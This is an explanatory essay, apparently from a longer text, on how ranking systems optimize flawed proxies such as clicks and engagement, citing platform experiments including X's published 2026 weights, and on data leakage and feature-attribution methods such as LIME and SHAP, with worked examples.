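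In 2018, Facebook adopted a new objective, "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), which favoured posts likely to start exchanges between people, such as comments. This makes sense if people comment on posts because they care about them, but they may also comment because they are furious. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study of Facebook and Twitter posts which found that people shared posts about the opposing political side about twice as often as posts about their own. In 2021, Facebook stopped using predicted comments and shares to move political posts up the feed.

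Facebook's surveys on MSI found little effect in either direction. In a 2018 experiment, the new ranking increased the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5%. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being between those who had the new ranking and a group kept on the old one for six months. These results don't show that the change was harmless. Cunningham and colleagues note that many publishers say they respond to ranking, so people who kept the old ranking were still choosing from posts written with the new one in mind.

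### What the quality terms did over months and years

Facebook's clickbait rating is an example of what Cunningham and colleagues call *quality metrics*, scores that an item receives regardless of who is looking at it. Most platforms give them substantial weight in ranking. Many workshop participants reported that quality and predicted engagement were negatively correlated, in which case selecting for engagement can make the feed worse.

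This correlation is hard to measure from a platform's own records. Suppose a feed shows an item only if the sum of its engagement and quality scores is high enough. An item that scores low on one must then score high on the other to be shown. The two scores will therefore tend to be negatively correlated among the items users see, even if they are uncorrelated among all the items the platform could have shown. The participants nevertheless thought the evidence was often sufficient. For example, one internal Facebook analysis found that users were less likely than average to call the posts with the widest reach "good for the world" and more likely to call them bad for it.

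Two experiments measured how the quality terms affect usage. Facebook gave a randomly chosen group of users a ranking with fewer quality terms. Removing the terms for clickbait and "ad farms" had the biggest impact. After a month, these users were more active by most measures, with about 0.4% more impressions. After two years, they were less active than everyone else.

YouTube ran the opposite experiment by lowering the scores of videos that it classified as "trashy" or "tabloid-style". Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks. By three months, it had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group without the change.

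If the companies had relied on a launch test of the usual one or two weeks, Facebook's engineers would have concluded that the clickbait term was reducing activity, and YouTube's engineers would have concluded that viewers wanted their tabloid videos back. The delay also fits the two-selves model fairly well, because a person who is shown more clickbait will click on it right away and only gradually decide that the site isn't worth visiting.

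The 2016 argument for explanations included no data to support its suggestion that clickbait might hurt retention. These results supply some of that evidence, but they aren't conclusive. Facebook removed several terms at once, so the decline over two years may not be due to clickbait alone, and the published summary gives the direction of the decline but not its size. Other platforms may also have run similar experiments, found no long-term benefit, and never talked about them. Still, the participants generally believed that many kinds of quality metric significantly increase long-term retention, and they were in a better position to know than outsiders.

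### The case for ranking by engagement

Platforms can show the newest posts first instead of ranking by engagement, and several have tested this on a random sample of their users. In 2020, Facebook and Instagram gave some people feeds in roughly chronological order, and over the next three months the time they spent fell by an average of 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. Twitter kept a group of users on a chronological feed from 2016 onwards, and they saw about 38% fewer posts a day. Workshop participants from multiple platforms said that retention also fell, and that the losses lasted for months or years.

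These losses are far larger than the fractions of a percent at stake in the quality-term experiments. They are good evidence that engagement predictions reflect something people want, since few people would return for years to a feed that gave them nothing. However, the feeds in the comparison came from the platforms' full production systems, which also included quality terms, so part of the advantage may come from those terms.

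Chronological feeds have problems too. Facebook's 2020 test of one raised the share of posts from untrustworthy sources by 70%, and Instagram's raised it by 20%. On Twitter, users with the chronological feed saw about 8% more posts that the company rated as marginally abusive. Removing the ranking model to get rid of clickbait would also remove whatever filters the platform has built into it.

Workshop participants found that the most valuable kinds of engagement for long-term retention were those that take time, effort or intent. A long comment tends to be worth more than a short one, and bookmarking a post or following its author is a better sign than a passing glance. The exact weight for each action is hard to estimate because a platform would need many large, long experiments to test the combinations.

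### Asking people what they want

The most direct replacement for a behavioural proxy is asking users. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already surveyed users about individual items, asking, for example, whether a post was worth their time. YouTube asks viewers to rate videos and has trained a model to predict how viewers it didn't survey would answer. When Facebook tested using predicted "worth your time" answers in ranking political posts in 2020, views of misinformation fell by 12% over 15 days.

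Another advantage of surveys over likes and comments is that a platform can put its questions to a random sample of people and posts, while most engagement comes from a small minority of users.

Survey answers depend heavily on the wording, though. Asking people whether a post makes them angry gets significantly different responses from asking whether it would anger others. On five-point scales, people mostly choose 4 or 5, so YouTube has offered a scale that runs from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding", with three grades of praise in between. Platforms also experiment with wording until the answers agree with quality measures they already have. Former Facebook employees have said that the company chose the question about whether a post is "good for the world" because the answers correlated with its other measures of misinformation. A question chosen this way can't serve as an independent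 check on those measures.

For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), a team of academics, recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023 without the company's involvement. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person, and also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants then saw all of these in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

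They rated the algorithm's tweets only slightly higher than the chronological feed's, by 0.06 standard deviations of the chronological feed's ratings. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a random tweet from the algorithm would be rated higher than a random tweet from the chronological feed about 52% of the time. They rated the algorithm's political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological feed's, which would reduce that figure to about 45%.

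Readers judged the political tweets that the algorithm picked to be much angrier than those in the chronological feed, by 0.75 standard deviations, and felt angrier after reading them. Across all tweets, the algorithm's picks were more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents. Following angry accounts is unlikely to explain this, because the chronological feed came from the accounts people followed.

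Twitter's own experiments show that the same kind of ranking gets people to spend more time on the site. The audit suggests that much of this extra use doesn't come from tweets people say they want more of. It can't show that users would be happier without the algorithm, since it measured reactions to twenty tweets on one occasion. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall, and they had agreed to install an extension for a paid survey. The audit's averages could also miss the value of a feed that might be worth opening for one excellent post in ten, because the audit would record the same "yes" for that post as for a mildly pleasant one.

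Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed based on what people said they wanted. They kept the ten highest-rated of the roughly twenty tweets each person had rated, breaking ties at random. This feed was happier and less angry than the algorithm's. It was also less partisan, but almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents. It had fewer attacks on the reader's own side but about as many on the other side.

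What people say they want is therefore also a flawed proxy, at least for anyone who hopes a feed will expose people to views they disagree with. Whether this is a fault is debatable, because a platform that aims to give people what they want on reflection may have to accept that they want to hear from their own side. Milli and colleagues contrast their result with an earlier study of Facebook, in which ranking by stated preferences reduced people's exposure to their own racial or religious group, while ranking by engagement increased it. They suggest that favouring one's political side may be partly a deliberate choice and not just a reflex.

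The simulation could choose from only twenty tweets, about half of which Twitter's algorithm had selected for engagement. Users might have welcomed civil posts from the other side if there had been any. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, the feed contained far less hostility towards political opponents and no more content from the reader's own side than the other two feeds.

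### X's formula in 2026

The audit describes Twitter's ranking in spring 2023 as a combination of predictions about ten kinds of engagement. Twitter became X that July. On 20 January 2026, the company published code for a newer system. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* describes the release and a promise by X's owner, Elon Musk, to update it every four weeks.

The description that X (2026) published with its release of 15 May lists fifteen actions. A single model looks at what a user has liked, replied to and shared in the past, and predicts the probability that the user will take each action on a given post. The score of the post is then

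$$\text{score} = \sum_i w_i \, P(\text{action}_i)$$

where the weights $w_i$ are positive for actions such as liking and replying and negative for blocking, muting, reporting or pressing "not interested". The company says that it has removed every feature that engineers had designed by hand. Engineers still choose the weights, so the formula states openly which behaviour X counts as good.

The weights themselves came in a later release, on 13 August. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, an article on a Russian security site, lists them:

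| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Copying the link to share it | 20 |
| Replying, quoting, or sending by direct message | 5 |
| Following the author | 4 |
| Reposting | 1 |
| Liking | 0.5 |
| Clicking on the post | 0.4 |
| Following a link to another site | 0.2 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 |
| Pressing "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 |
| Reporting the post | −234 |

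Some readers concluded that a single report cancels out 468 likes. The next day, X added a note explaining that the weights multiply probabilities, not counts. On average, a report is more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so its weight has to be huge for reports to matter.

Suppose a user has a 4% chance of liking post A and a 0.2% chance of replying to it. The formula gives A a score of 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.03. Post B is more provocative, with a 2% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.01 + 0.05 = 0.06, twice as much. The formula treats friendly and angry replies the same. But if B also has a 0.1% chance of making the user press "not interested", it loses 0.043 and drops to 0.017, below A.

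The negative weights therefore let X subtract some of the engagement that people regret, but only if they report it. According to the workshop, only a few percent of users on most platforms use any ranking control other than following accounts. Such feedback can still be useful when it is rare. Facebook trained a model on lightweight signals, such as clicks on the "X" button in the corner of a post, and used it in ranking. Survey answers saying that posts were worth people's time rose by 3.3%, and "viral inflammatory content" became 8–10% less common.

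X has kept adjusting the formula since August. In October, Musk said the company was developing models to better predict how long people view a post and whether they read it to the end, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026). Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a commentator's summary of the published code, reports that the weight on "not interested" had gone from −43.2 to −55.72 by December.

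The December code can also label posts that push people to reply, share or click. A post labelled as pushing for replies gets no credit for its predicted replies, and the same rule applies to shares and clicks. Mick couldn't confirm that this feature was on, because one of the switches isn't in the public code. If it is on, X is using roughly the solution Facebook adopted in 2016, a classifier that recognises bait and corrects a ranking that would otherwise reward it.

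Publishing the weights makes X's choice of proxies unusually easy to criticise. It doesn't show which features of a post lead the model to predict a reply, because those patterns are spread through a large neural network trained on users' behaviour. Leibniz-HBI, a German media research institute, doubted in its commentary *Code of X's Algorithm Published* that releasing part of the code would bring clarity, partly because the role of X's Grok model in the ranking was unclear.

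### An experiment on three platforms at once

Outside researchers can now change a platform's ranking for consenting users without the company's help. Stray, Baker and colleagues did so on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 US presidential election (*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, 2026). Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted the posts each site was about to show and sent them to the researchers' server, which could reorder, remove or add posts.

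The 9,386 participants either kept the platforms' own ranking or got one of five alternatives:

- **Uprank Bridging** moved up posts that a classifier rated highly for qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- **Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic** did the same and also moved down insults, moral outrage and attacks on people's identity.
- **Challenging Stereotypes** replaced political posts with ones in which liberals took positions typical of conservatives, or the reverse.
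- **Diverse Approval** replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to find valuable.
- **Add News** inserted articles on subjects that matched the user's feed, from 95 credible news sources across the political spectrum.

The researchers chose the first two themselves and selected the others through a competition. All five pursue a social goal, but they also rely on proxies, because they use classifiers' ratings in place of a direct measure of whether a post brings people together.

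The main outcome was affective polarisation, or how much more warmly people feel about their own party than about the other one. Averaged over the five alternatives, it fell by 0.027 standard deviations. On a scale from 0 to 100, the gap between people's feelings about the two parties shrank by about 1.5 points, roughly as much as it has grown every two and a half years in the United States in recent decades. "Add News" and "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" had the largest effects and were the only two with statistically significant effects on their own. The experiment found no effect on well-being or, more surprisingly, on knowledge of the news.

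The new rankings reduced active use of Facebook by 0.37 minutes per person per day and of Reddit by 0.2 minutes, but increased active use of X by 0.32 minutes. If X's own ranking had already maximized the time people spent there, no outsider could have increased it. Stray and colleagues conclude that a feed that is better for society need not be worse for business. This may well be true, but the extension changed all three sites for the same people at the same time, so some of them may have moved from Facebook and Reddit to X. Total active use of the three sites fell by about a quarter of a minute a day. The extension also worked only on desktop computers, and most people use social media mainly on their phones.

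Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations on an index of four questions. "Add News" and "Challenging Stereotypes" accounted for most of the decline. Both added posts to people's feeds from accounts they hadn't chosen to follow. Stray and colleagues suggest that these posts may have displaced others that people valued, or that the news itself was upsetting. "Add News" reduced polarisation the most but also did the most to make the feed less pleasant, so a platform that adopted it would have to weigh one effect against the other.

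## Data leakage and how it differs from a badly chosen target

A ranking model that has learned to favour clickbait still predicts clicks accurately. A model with a data leak, by contrast, scores very well on held-out data but fails in use, because some of the information it relied on is not available before the outcome is known.

*Leakage in data mining* (Kaufman and colleagues, 2012) defines leakage as the introduction of information about the target that "should not be legitimately available to mine from". What counts as legitimate depends on what the model is for. *Medical Data Mining* (Rosset, Perlich and colleagues, 2009) gives a rule for models that predict the future. If the model has to make its prediction at time t, every feature must have the value it had at time t, unaltered by anything that happened later, including the outcome. This rule is often hard to follow because many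 databases overwrite old values without keeping a record of them.

### A feature that exists only after the click

Suppose the news site's log has a column called "seconds spent reading", with a value for each time a headline is shown. The value is at least one if the reader clicked and zero otherwise. An engineer includes the column as a feature, reasonably assuming that reading time indicates interest.

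A common measure of such a model is the AUC (area under the ROC curve). It equals the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen click a higher score than a randomly chosen non-click, with a tie counting as half. If 1,000 held-out showings include 50 clicks and 950 non-clicks, there are 50 × 950 = 47,500 pairs to compare. Reading time is above zero for every click and zero for every non-click, so the model ranks all 47,500 pairs correctly and its AUC is 1.0.

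Once the model is live, it has to score each headline before the site shows it. Nobody has read anything yet, so reading time is zero for every headline. All 47,500 pairs are tied, so the AUC is 0.5, the same as guessing.

A real model would also have other features, such as the article's subject and the reader's interests, but it would tend to learn little from them because reading time already accounts for every click in the training data. Its predicted probabilities would be wrong too. Having learned that zero seconds of reading means no click, the model might give every headline a 0.1% chance of being clicked. If readers actually click 5% of the time, its average log-loss is 0.35, compared with 0.20 for a model that ignores all the features and always predicts 5%.

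In the earlier worked example, the model that learned to reward bait headlines has an AUC of only about 0.55 on held-out data, but its AUC stays the same after launch. An engineer who compared it with the leaky model by held-out AUC would choose the leaky model.

How long someone read on earlier visits is a legitimate feature, because the site knows it before choosing the next headline. Reading time on the current visit can be a leak if used as an input, but it can improve the target. Facebook used time away from the site in roughly this way in 2014.

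A public contest to predict ad clicks, run with data from the company Outbrain, had a similar fault. According to Innovecs' *Introduction to Data Analysis Competitions Based on Kaggle Platform*, entrants could work out from the click log that a user had clicked certain ads.

### Features recorded after the outcome

Leaks of this kind often reverse cause and effect. Claudia Perlich, who has won several data-mining contests, gave an example in a lecture summarised in mathbabe's *Columbia Data Science course, week 12* (2012). In one contest, the task was to predict which of a retailer's customers would spend a lot, and "free shipping" was an excellent predictor. Customers got free shipping because they had spent a lot, so the feature was useless for predicting how much new customers would spend.

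Leakage can also be harder to spot when some of the data was collected later than the rest. Rosset and colleagues describe a model that predicted which companies would buy certain IBM products. It combined records up to a fixed date with text from the companies' websites, but the team could get only the current version of each site. Companies that had bought IBM's Websphere software often mentioned it there, so the word appeared to predict a purchase that had already happened. The team deleted the obvious words by hand and acknowledged that subtler leaks might remain.

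Removing the answer from a dataset can leave a trace that reveals it. In a 2008 contest run by INFORMS, a professional society for operations research, entrants had to identify hospital records of patients with pneumonia. The organisers removed the pneumonia codes from the records, so any record marked as concerning a medical condition but left with no condition codes had to be a pneumonia case. Rosset and colleagues estimated that this trace alone gave an AUC of 0.84, compared with the runner-up's overall score of 0.83.

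Their winning entry scored 0.88 with a feature that explicitly encoded the trace. It scored the same without that feature, probably because software that built features automatically had captured the same trace. A model can therefore benefit from a leak that its makers never noticed. One warning sign was a jump in AUC from 0.80 to 0.88 in another of the team's models, after they just switched from treating the number of condition codes as a quantity to treating it as a set of categories.

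### Patient IDs that predicted cancer

The patient-ID case that Ribeiro and colleagues used to argue for explanations comes from the 2008 KDD Cup, a contest that used breast X-ray data from Siemens. In *Breast Cancer Identification*, Perlich, Melville and colleagues (2008) describe how they won. The training data covered 1,712 patients, of whom 118 had cancer. Siemens's software had marked 102,294 suspicious spots in the images, 623 of them malignant, and described each spot with 117 numerical features. The organisers didn't explain what the features meant.

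The team found that the patients' ID numbers fell into groups with very different rates of cancer:

| Patient ID | Patients | Share with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 20,000 | 254 | 36% |
| 100,000 to 500,000 | 414 | 1% |
| 4,000,000 to 4,870,000 | 21 | 86% |
| Above 4,870,000 | 1,023 | 0% |

The pattern also held in the contest's test data, so held-out accuracy rewarded any model that used it.

In the contest's first task, entrants ranked the spots by how likely they were to be malignant. Adding the ID group raised the score of a simple model from 0.0834 to 0.0882 in the team's own tests, where a perfect score is 0.1. The effect was much larger in the second task, which was to list as many healthy patients as possible without including anyone who had cancer. On the training data, models without the IDs typically listed a patient with cancer within the first 200 or so, while models with the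 IDs reached around 1,100 patients before doing so. The team submitted a list of 1,020 patients and won by a wide margin.

Perlich and colleagues guessed that the data came from different institutions, such as a screening centre with few cancer patients and a treatment centre with many. The organisers later explained that they had combined data from different periods to get more cancer cases. In either case, the ID numbers reflected how the dataset was put together, so a hospital couldn't use them to diagnose new patients.

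Deleting the IDs would not have removed the leak. If images from different sources differed slightly, for example because of how the machines were calibrated, a model could identify the source from the image and infer the cancer rate from that. To test this, Perlich and colleagues tried to predict each patient's ID group from the 117 features, using only the non-malignant spots. They could identify the lowest group with an AUC of 0.865 and the highest with 0.75. They concluded that every entrant had probably benefited from the leak without knowing it, and that all the reported results were likely too high.

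This makes the case less favourable to explanations than it first appears. Ribeiro and colleagues thought the problem would be extremely hard to spot from the raw data and the predictions, but the winning team spotted it by plotting just those, in the form of IDs, labels and a simple model's scores. An explanation would list the ID only if an engineer had given it to the model, which few would do. Without the ID, the explanation would list some of the 117 unnamed features, and a reviewer could not see that they partly identified where an image came from.

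Even an ID is sometimes legitimate to use. Rosset and colleagues point out that if the groups had corresponded to regions with different cancer rates, and the model were meant for those same regions, the information would have been fair to use. Giving the model the region directly would still have been better.

### Overlap and whole-dataset statistics

A leak can also come from how engineers split and prepare the data, even when every feature is legitimate. In the simplest case, the same row, or another image of the same patient, is in both the training and the test data. The model can then do well by remembering those cases. *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (2026) found that the highest reported accuracies on two tests of AI systems that read microscope slides coincided with more than 90% overlap in patient cases. Differences in difficulty between the tests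 may explain some of this.

Engineers can accidentally create overlap between training and test data. When one outcome is rare, they often add artificial examples of it by blending similar real ones. If they do this before splitting the data, a blend can end up in the training set while one of the real examples used to make it is in the test set. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026), an audit of a benchmark for predicting which telephone customers will leave, describes leakage as the main explanation in the literature for implausibly high accuracy on such datasets.

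When engineers compute statistics over the whole dataset, those statistics can carry information from the test rows too. Suppose they use target encoding to replace each publisher's name with its click-through rate, and they compute that rate over the entire log. If a publisher has only two showings, one of them in the test set, half of its rate comes from the answer the model is supposed to predict. If it has fifty showings, with one in the test set, only a fiftieth of the rate comes from that answer.

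Sharma (2026), in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, measured this with a category that was pure noise. Computing the encoding over all the data raised the AUC by 0.059 when each category had about two rows, and by 0.006 when it had fifty. Sharma also tested several kinds of leak on eight small datasets, comparing each leaky model with a clean one trained on the same split. On average, target encoding added 0.024, choosing features using the test labels added 0.019, and copying a fifth of the test rows into training added 0.015. Rescaling the features or filling in missing values with medians from the whole dataset made almost no difference.

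Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, found much the same on 2,047 datasets. Statistics that didn't involve the labels changed the AUC very little, even though textbooks warn about them most prominently. Trying several models and reporting the one that did best on the test data inflated the AUC by 0.040 on average, and picking the best of ten random starting points inflated it by 0.045. The inflation from picking starting points had disappeared by 5,000 rows, so it should matter little for a news site with millions of showings.

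More data doesn't reduce a leak like reading time, however, because the feature reveals the outcome in every row. Sharma's benchmark leaves out features recorded after the outcome, so its averages may not hold for data that hasn't been checked for such features.

### Leakage in published science

Kapoor and Narayanan collected 22 reviews that had found errors in 17 scientific fields in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (2023). Leakage was a problem in every field, and the errors affected 294 papers. By May 2024, their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 41 reviews, 30 fields and 648 papers. Roth still cited that total in 2026.

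The rates vary widely. One review found pitfalls in 156 of 171 papers on predicting legal decisions, while another found them in 11 of 58 papers on software engineering. We can't use these figures to estimate how common leakage is in science overall, because the list includes only reviews that found errors. But the total is probably too low, since most of the reviewers read the papers without checking the code.

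Kapoor and Narayanan also re-analysed research on predicting civil wars. They found 12 papers with a proper test set and complete code and data. Four contained leaks, and these were the only four that claimed complex models were much better than logistic regression, which political scientists had used for decades. Correcting the errors eliminated the advantage in three of them and shrank the gap in AUC from 0.14 to 0.01 in the fourth.

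Three of these four papers had mishandled missing values, the kind of mistake that barely mattered in Sharma's and Roth's experiments. The difference probably comes from how the missing values were filled in. Sharma used the column median, which leaks very little information, but a method that estimates each missing value from the rest of the row can leak much more, especially if the row includes the outcome.

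### Leakage, spurious correlation and a wrong target compared

Kapoor and Narayanan define leakage as a spurious relationship that arises from how people collected, sampled or processed the data. It is useful to distinguish information that is missing when the model is in use from a cue that is present but no longer means the same thing. *Controlling Leaks*, an article from Statistics.com, describes a model for detecting skin cancer that relied on rulers in the photographs. Doctors had placed rulers only beside moles they thought likely to be malignant. If patients used the model on their own photos, a ruler could still appear, but it would no longer be evidence of cancer. The patient IDs could reasonably fit either category.

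A badly chosen target is a different problem. Kapoor and Narayanan's survey lists an outcome variable that is "a poor proxy" under data quality, separately from leakage. For a site that wants satisfied readers, the faults compare as follows:

| | Leakage | Spurious correlation | Badly chosen target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the label right? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Does the signal survive deployment? | No | Only where the same link holds | Yes |
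| Does held-out accuracy reveal the fault? | No, though a score may look too good | Only on data from another source | No |
| Does a live test on clicks reveal it? | Yes | Yes, if the link fails for the readers in the test | No |

The "yes" for the label in the first two columns means only that those faults can occur even when the label is good. A click model can easily have both a leak and the wrong target.

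The last row matters most for a news site. Suppose half the available headlines are bait and the current ranking gives them 90% of showings, which produces 58 clicks per 1,000, as in the earlier example. The engineers replace it with the leaky model, which can't tell headlines apart and in effect ranks them at random. Clicks fall to 50 per 1,000, and by the earlier formula for test sizes, about 10,000 readers in each group are enough to detect a drop that large. The engineers have to count the clicks directly. If they instead recompute the AUC from the next day's log, the model will look perfect again because the reading times will have been filled in.

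If the site instead starts with a random order and tests the click model against it, the same difference in clicks counts in the model's favour. The engineers launch the model, although fewer readers end up satisfied. A longer test on clicks would only make the engineers more confident, at least until readers began to leave.

Kapoor and Narayanan note that trying a model on a small scale is one of the most common recommendations for finding leaks, but that it works only for models that are part of a product. A political scientist, for example, can't use a two-week trial to test a claim about what predicts civil war.

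Repairing a leak can make a bad target more harmful. Without the reading-time column, the model has to learn from headlines, and it becomes good enough at predicting clicks to fill the site with clickbait. A reviewer who checks whether each feature was known before the click would reject reading time but accept "withholds information", because the headline is available from the start and does attract clicks. To object to that feature, the reviewer has to ask whether the site should reward such headlines, which can't be determined from timestamps.

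## How explanation methods show what a model rewards

A reviewer can object to a feature only after someone finds out that the model uses it. This is easy for the one-feature click model because its score is a sum. For a bait headline, the base of −3.18 plus 0.43 for withholding information gives −2.75, or a 6% chance of a click.

Real ranking models combine thousands of features or process text with a neural network, so nobody can read off a sum like this. Most feature attribution methods construct such a sum for one prediction at a time.

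### LIME

LIME treats the model as a black box. It alters the input many times, records how the prediction changes, and fits a simple model to the results.

The site's model may convert the headline "You won't believe what the mayor found" into hundreds of numbers that mean nothing to a person, so LIME uses a separate *interpretable representation*, a row of seven ones and zeros showing which words are present. It then deletes words at random to produce altered headlines, or *perturbed samples*, and runs the model on each. It gives more weight to samples closer to the original, using the formula $\pi_x(z) = \exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$, where D is the distance between the original x and the sample z, and σ controls how quickly the weight falls as that distance grows.

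The explanation is the solution to

$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g \in G}\ \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

f(z) is the model's prediction for an altered headline, and z′ is that headline's row of ones and zeros. G is the set of permitted explanations, here weighted sums of words. The first term is the weighted squared loss, which is large if the explanation g disagrees with the model on headlines close to the original. The second term, Ω, penalises complex explanations. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues set it to infinity for any explanation with more than K words, using a K of 6 or 10 in their experiments. Finding the best K words exactly would take too long, so LIME first picks K words with the lasso, a form of regression that sets most weights to zero, and then fits their weights by least squares.

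Suppose the site's software decides that a headline withholds information if it contains both "won't" and "believe". The model then predicts 6% when both words are present and 4% otherwise. Deleting any other word changes nothing, so only four versions matter. Give the full headline a weight of 1, the versions missing one of the two words 0.5 each, and the version missing both 0.25. The best fit has a base of 3.1% and these weights:

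| Word | Weight (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| won't | +1.3 |
| believe | +1.3 |
| You, what, the, mayor, found | 0 |

They add up to 5.8%, close to the model's 6%. If all four versions counted equally, the total would be 5.5%. The proximity weights make the explanation more accurate for the headline being explained but less accurate for the version with both words deleted, where it gives 3.1% and the model gives 4%.

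LIME uses only words here, so this list can't include "withholds information", though an editor would probably recognise the tease from it. Similarly, Ribeiro and colleagues point out that no list of image patches can explain why a model labels sepia photographs "retro". A weighted sum may also fit the model badly even close to the original input, but LIME can measure and report how well it fits.

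Ribeiro and colleagues explained a classifier that distinguished posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. The words behind one prediction included "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting", which comes from the message headers, appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism.

### Which predictions to look at

A reviewer with time for ten explanations shouldn't spend them on ten headlines that all say "won't believe". LIME's authors therefore added a selection step called *submodular pick*. It puts the explanations in a table W, with a row for each headline, a column for each word, and the size of the word's weight in each cell. The importance of word j is

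$$I_j = \sqrt{\sum_i W_{ij}}$$

The procedure first picks the headline whose words have the highest total importance. It then repeatedly adds the headline that contributes the most importance from words the reviewer hasn't yet seen, until it reaches the reviewer's limit.

For example, suppose the explanations for two headlines each list "won't" and "believe", a third lists only "believe", and a fourth lists "senator" and "budget", all with weights of 1. The importances are 1.73 for "believe", 1.41 for "won't", and 1 for each of the other two words. With a limit of two headlines, the procedure picks one of the first two and then the fourth, so the reviewer sees all four words. This method doesn't always find the best set, but the set it picks always has at least 63% of the best set's total importance.

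The selection favours words that appear in many explanations. If clickbait takes a hundred forms, each with its own wording, each word may look unimportant even though the model rewards them all for the same reason.

### Shapley values

LIME's explanation added up to 5.8% when the model predicted 6%. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed SHAP, a method whose weights account for the whole prediction. They proved that only one explanation of this additive kind meets three requirements:

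- The base and the weights add up to the model's prediction.
- A feature that is missing from the input gets no weight.
- If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are, its weight doesn't fall.

The solution is the *Shapley value*, which comes from game theory, where it divides a payoff among players who earned it together. With M features, the value for feature i is

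$$\phi_i = \sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr]$$

where S runs over every set of the other features, |S| is the number of features in the set, and f(S) is the prediction when the model knows only those features. This is the same as adding the features one at a time, noting how much the prediction changes when feature i arrives, and averaging over every possible order.

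Suppose a model predicts these click rates:

| | Not about a celebrity | About a celebrity |
|---|---|---|
| Plain headline | 4% | 5% |
| Withholds information | 6% | 9% |

For a headline that withholds information about a celebrity, the two features together add 5 percentage points to the base of 4%. If withholding information is added first, it contributes 2 points and the celebrity then contributes 3. If the celebrity is added first, it contributes 1 point and withholding information then contributes 4. Averaging over the two orders gives 3 points for withholding information and 2 for the celebrity, which bring the total to 9%.

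In the mayor headline, "won't" and "believe" would each get 1 point, giving 4 + 1 + 1 = 6%. Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's regression produces Shapley values if its proximity weights follow a particular formula. That formula gives infinite weight to the full input and to the input with everything deleted, so the explanation has to match the model exactly on both.

The celebrity example treats a missing feature as a "no". SHAP instead averages the prediction over the values that the missing feature takes in the data, so its base is the average prediction. For a linear model with independent features, SHAP gives feature $j$ a contribution of $\phi_j = w_j(x_j - \bar{x}_j)$, where $\bar{x}_j$ is the feature's average. In the one-feature click model, half the headlines are bait, so the average of "withholds information" is 0.5. The base is then −2.96, and a bait headline gets +0.21 instead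 of +0.43. Both splits are correct, but they differ because SHAP compares the headline with an average headline instead of a plain one.

Once the ranking has filled the log with clickbait, SHAP can make clickbait look unimportant. If 90% of headlines are bait, the same headline gets only +0.04, although the model's weight hasn't changed. Engineers can avoid this by choosing a fixed comparison, such as a set of plain headlines.

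Calculating SHAP values exactly requires a prediction for every subset of features. Thirty features have more than a billion subsets, so SHAP usually estimates the values from a sample. Its general-purpose estimation method also assumes that features are independent, which is often untrue of text.

### A leak in the explanations

A leak like the reading-time column is much easier to see. Suppose the leaky model predicts a 0.1% chance of a click when reading time is zero and 99.9% when it isn't. In log-odds, the presence of any reading time is worth +13.8. If readers click on 5% of showings, the base is −6.2 and the SHAP values are:

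| Held-out showing | Reading time | Withholds information |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked | +13.1 | about 0 |
| Not clicked | −0.7 | about 0 |

Reading time ranks first in every explanation, whether or not the reader clicked. A reviewer who knows when the site records reading time can reject it as an input without having an opinion about journalism. The explanations don't show whether the model rewards clickbait headlines, so the engineers have to remove the leak, retrain the model and explain it again to find out.

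### Importance across the site, and ablation

Engineers often want one number for how important a feature is overall. A common choice is the average size of its SHAP values, ignoring their signs. Another approach is *ablation*, which means removing the feature and seeing what happens. The engineers can delete it from the input of the existing model or train a new model without it. Each method measures something different:

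| Method | What it measures | Result for "withholds information" |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution for one headline | How much the feature moved this score | +0.43 compared with a plain headline |
| Average size of SHAP values | How much it moves scores across the site | 0.21 |
| Deleting it from the input | What the existing model predicts without it | Falls from 6% to 4% |
| Retraining without it | How well a new model can predict clicks without it | Log-loss rises from 0.1975 to 0.1985 |

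In the last row, losing the feature makes predictions only about 0.5% worse, even though it is the only reason this model ranks bait above plain headlines. Most showings end without a click whatever the headline says, so even a feature that determines the whole ranking can have little effect on the average loss. An engineer who looked only at the loss might wrongly conclude that the feature hardly matters.

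Retraining without a feature can also mislead when other features carry the same information. In the breast-cancer contest, removing the patient IDs might have reduced accuracy only a little, because the image features carried part of the same leak. A large drop is more informative. When the news site's engineers remove reading time and retrain, the AUC falls from 1.0 to about 0.55, which shows that nearly all of the model's apparent skill came from that one column.

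### Models that are readable by design

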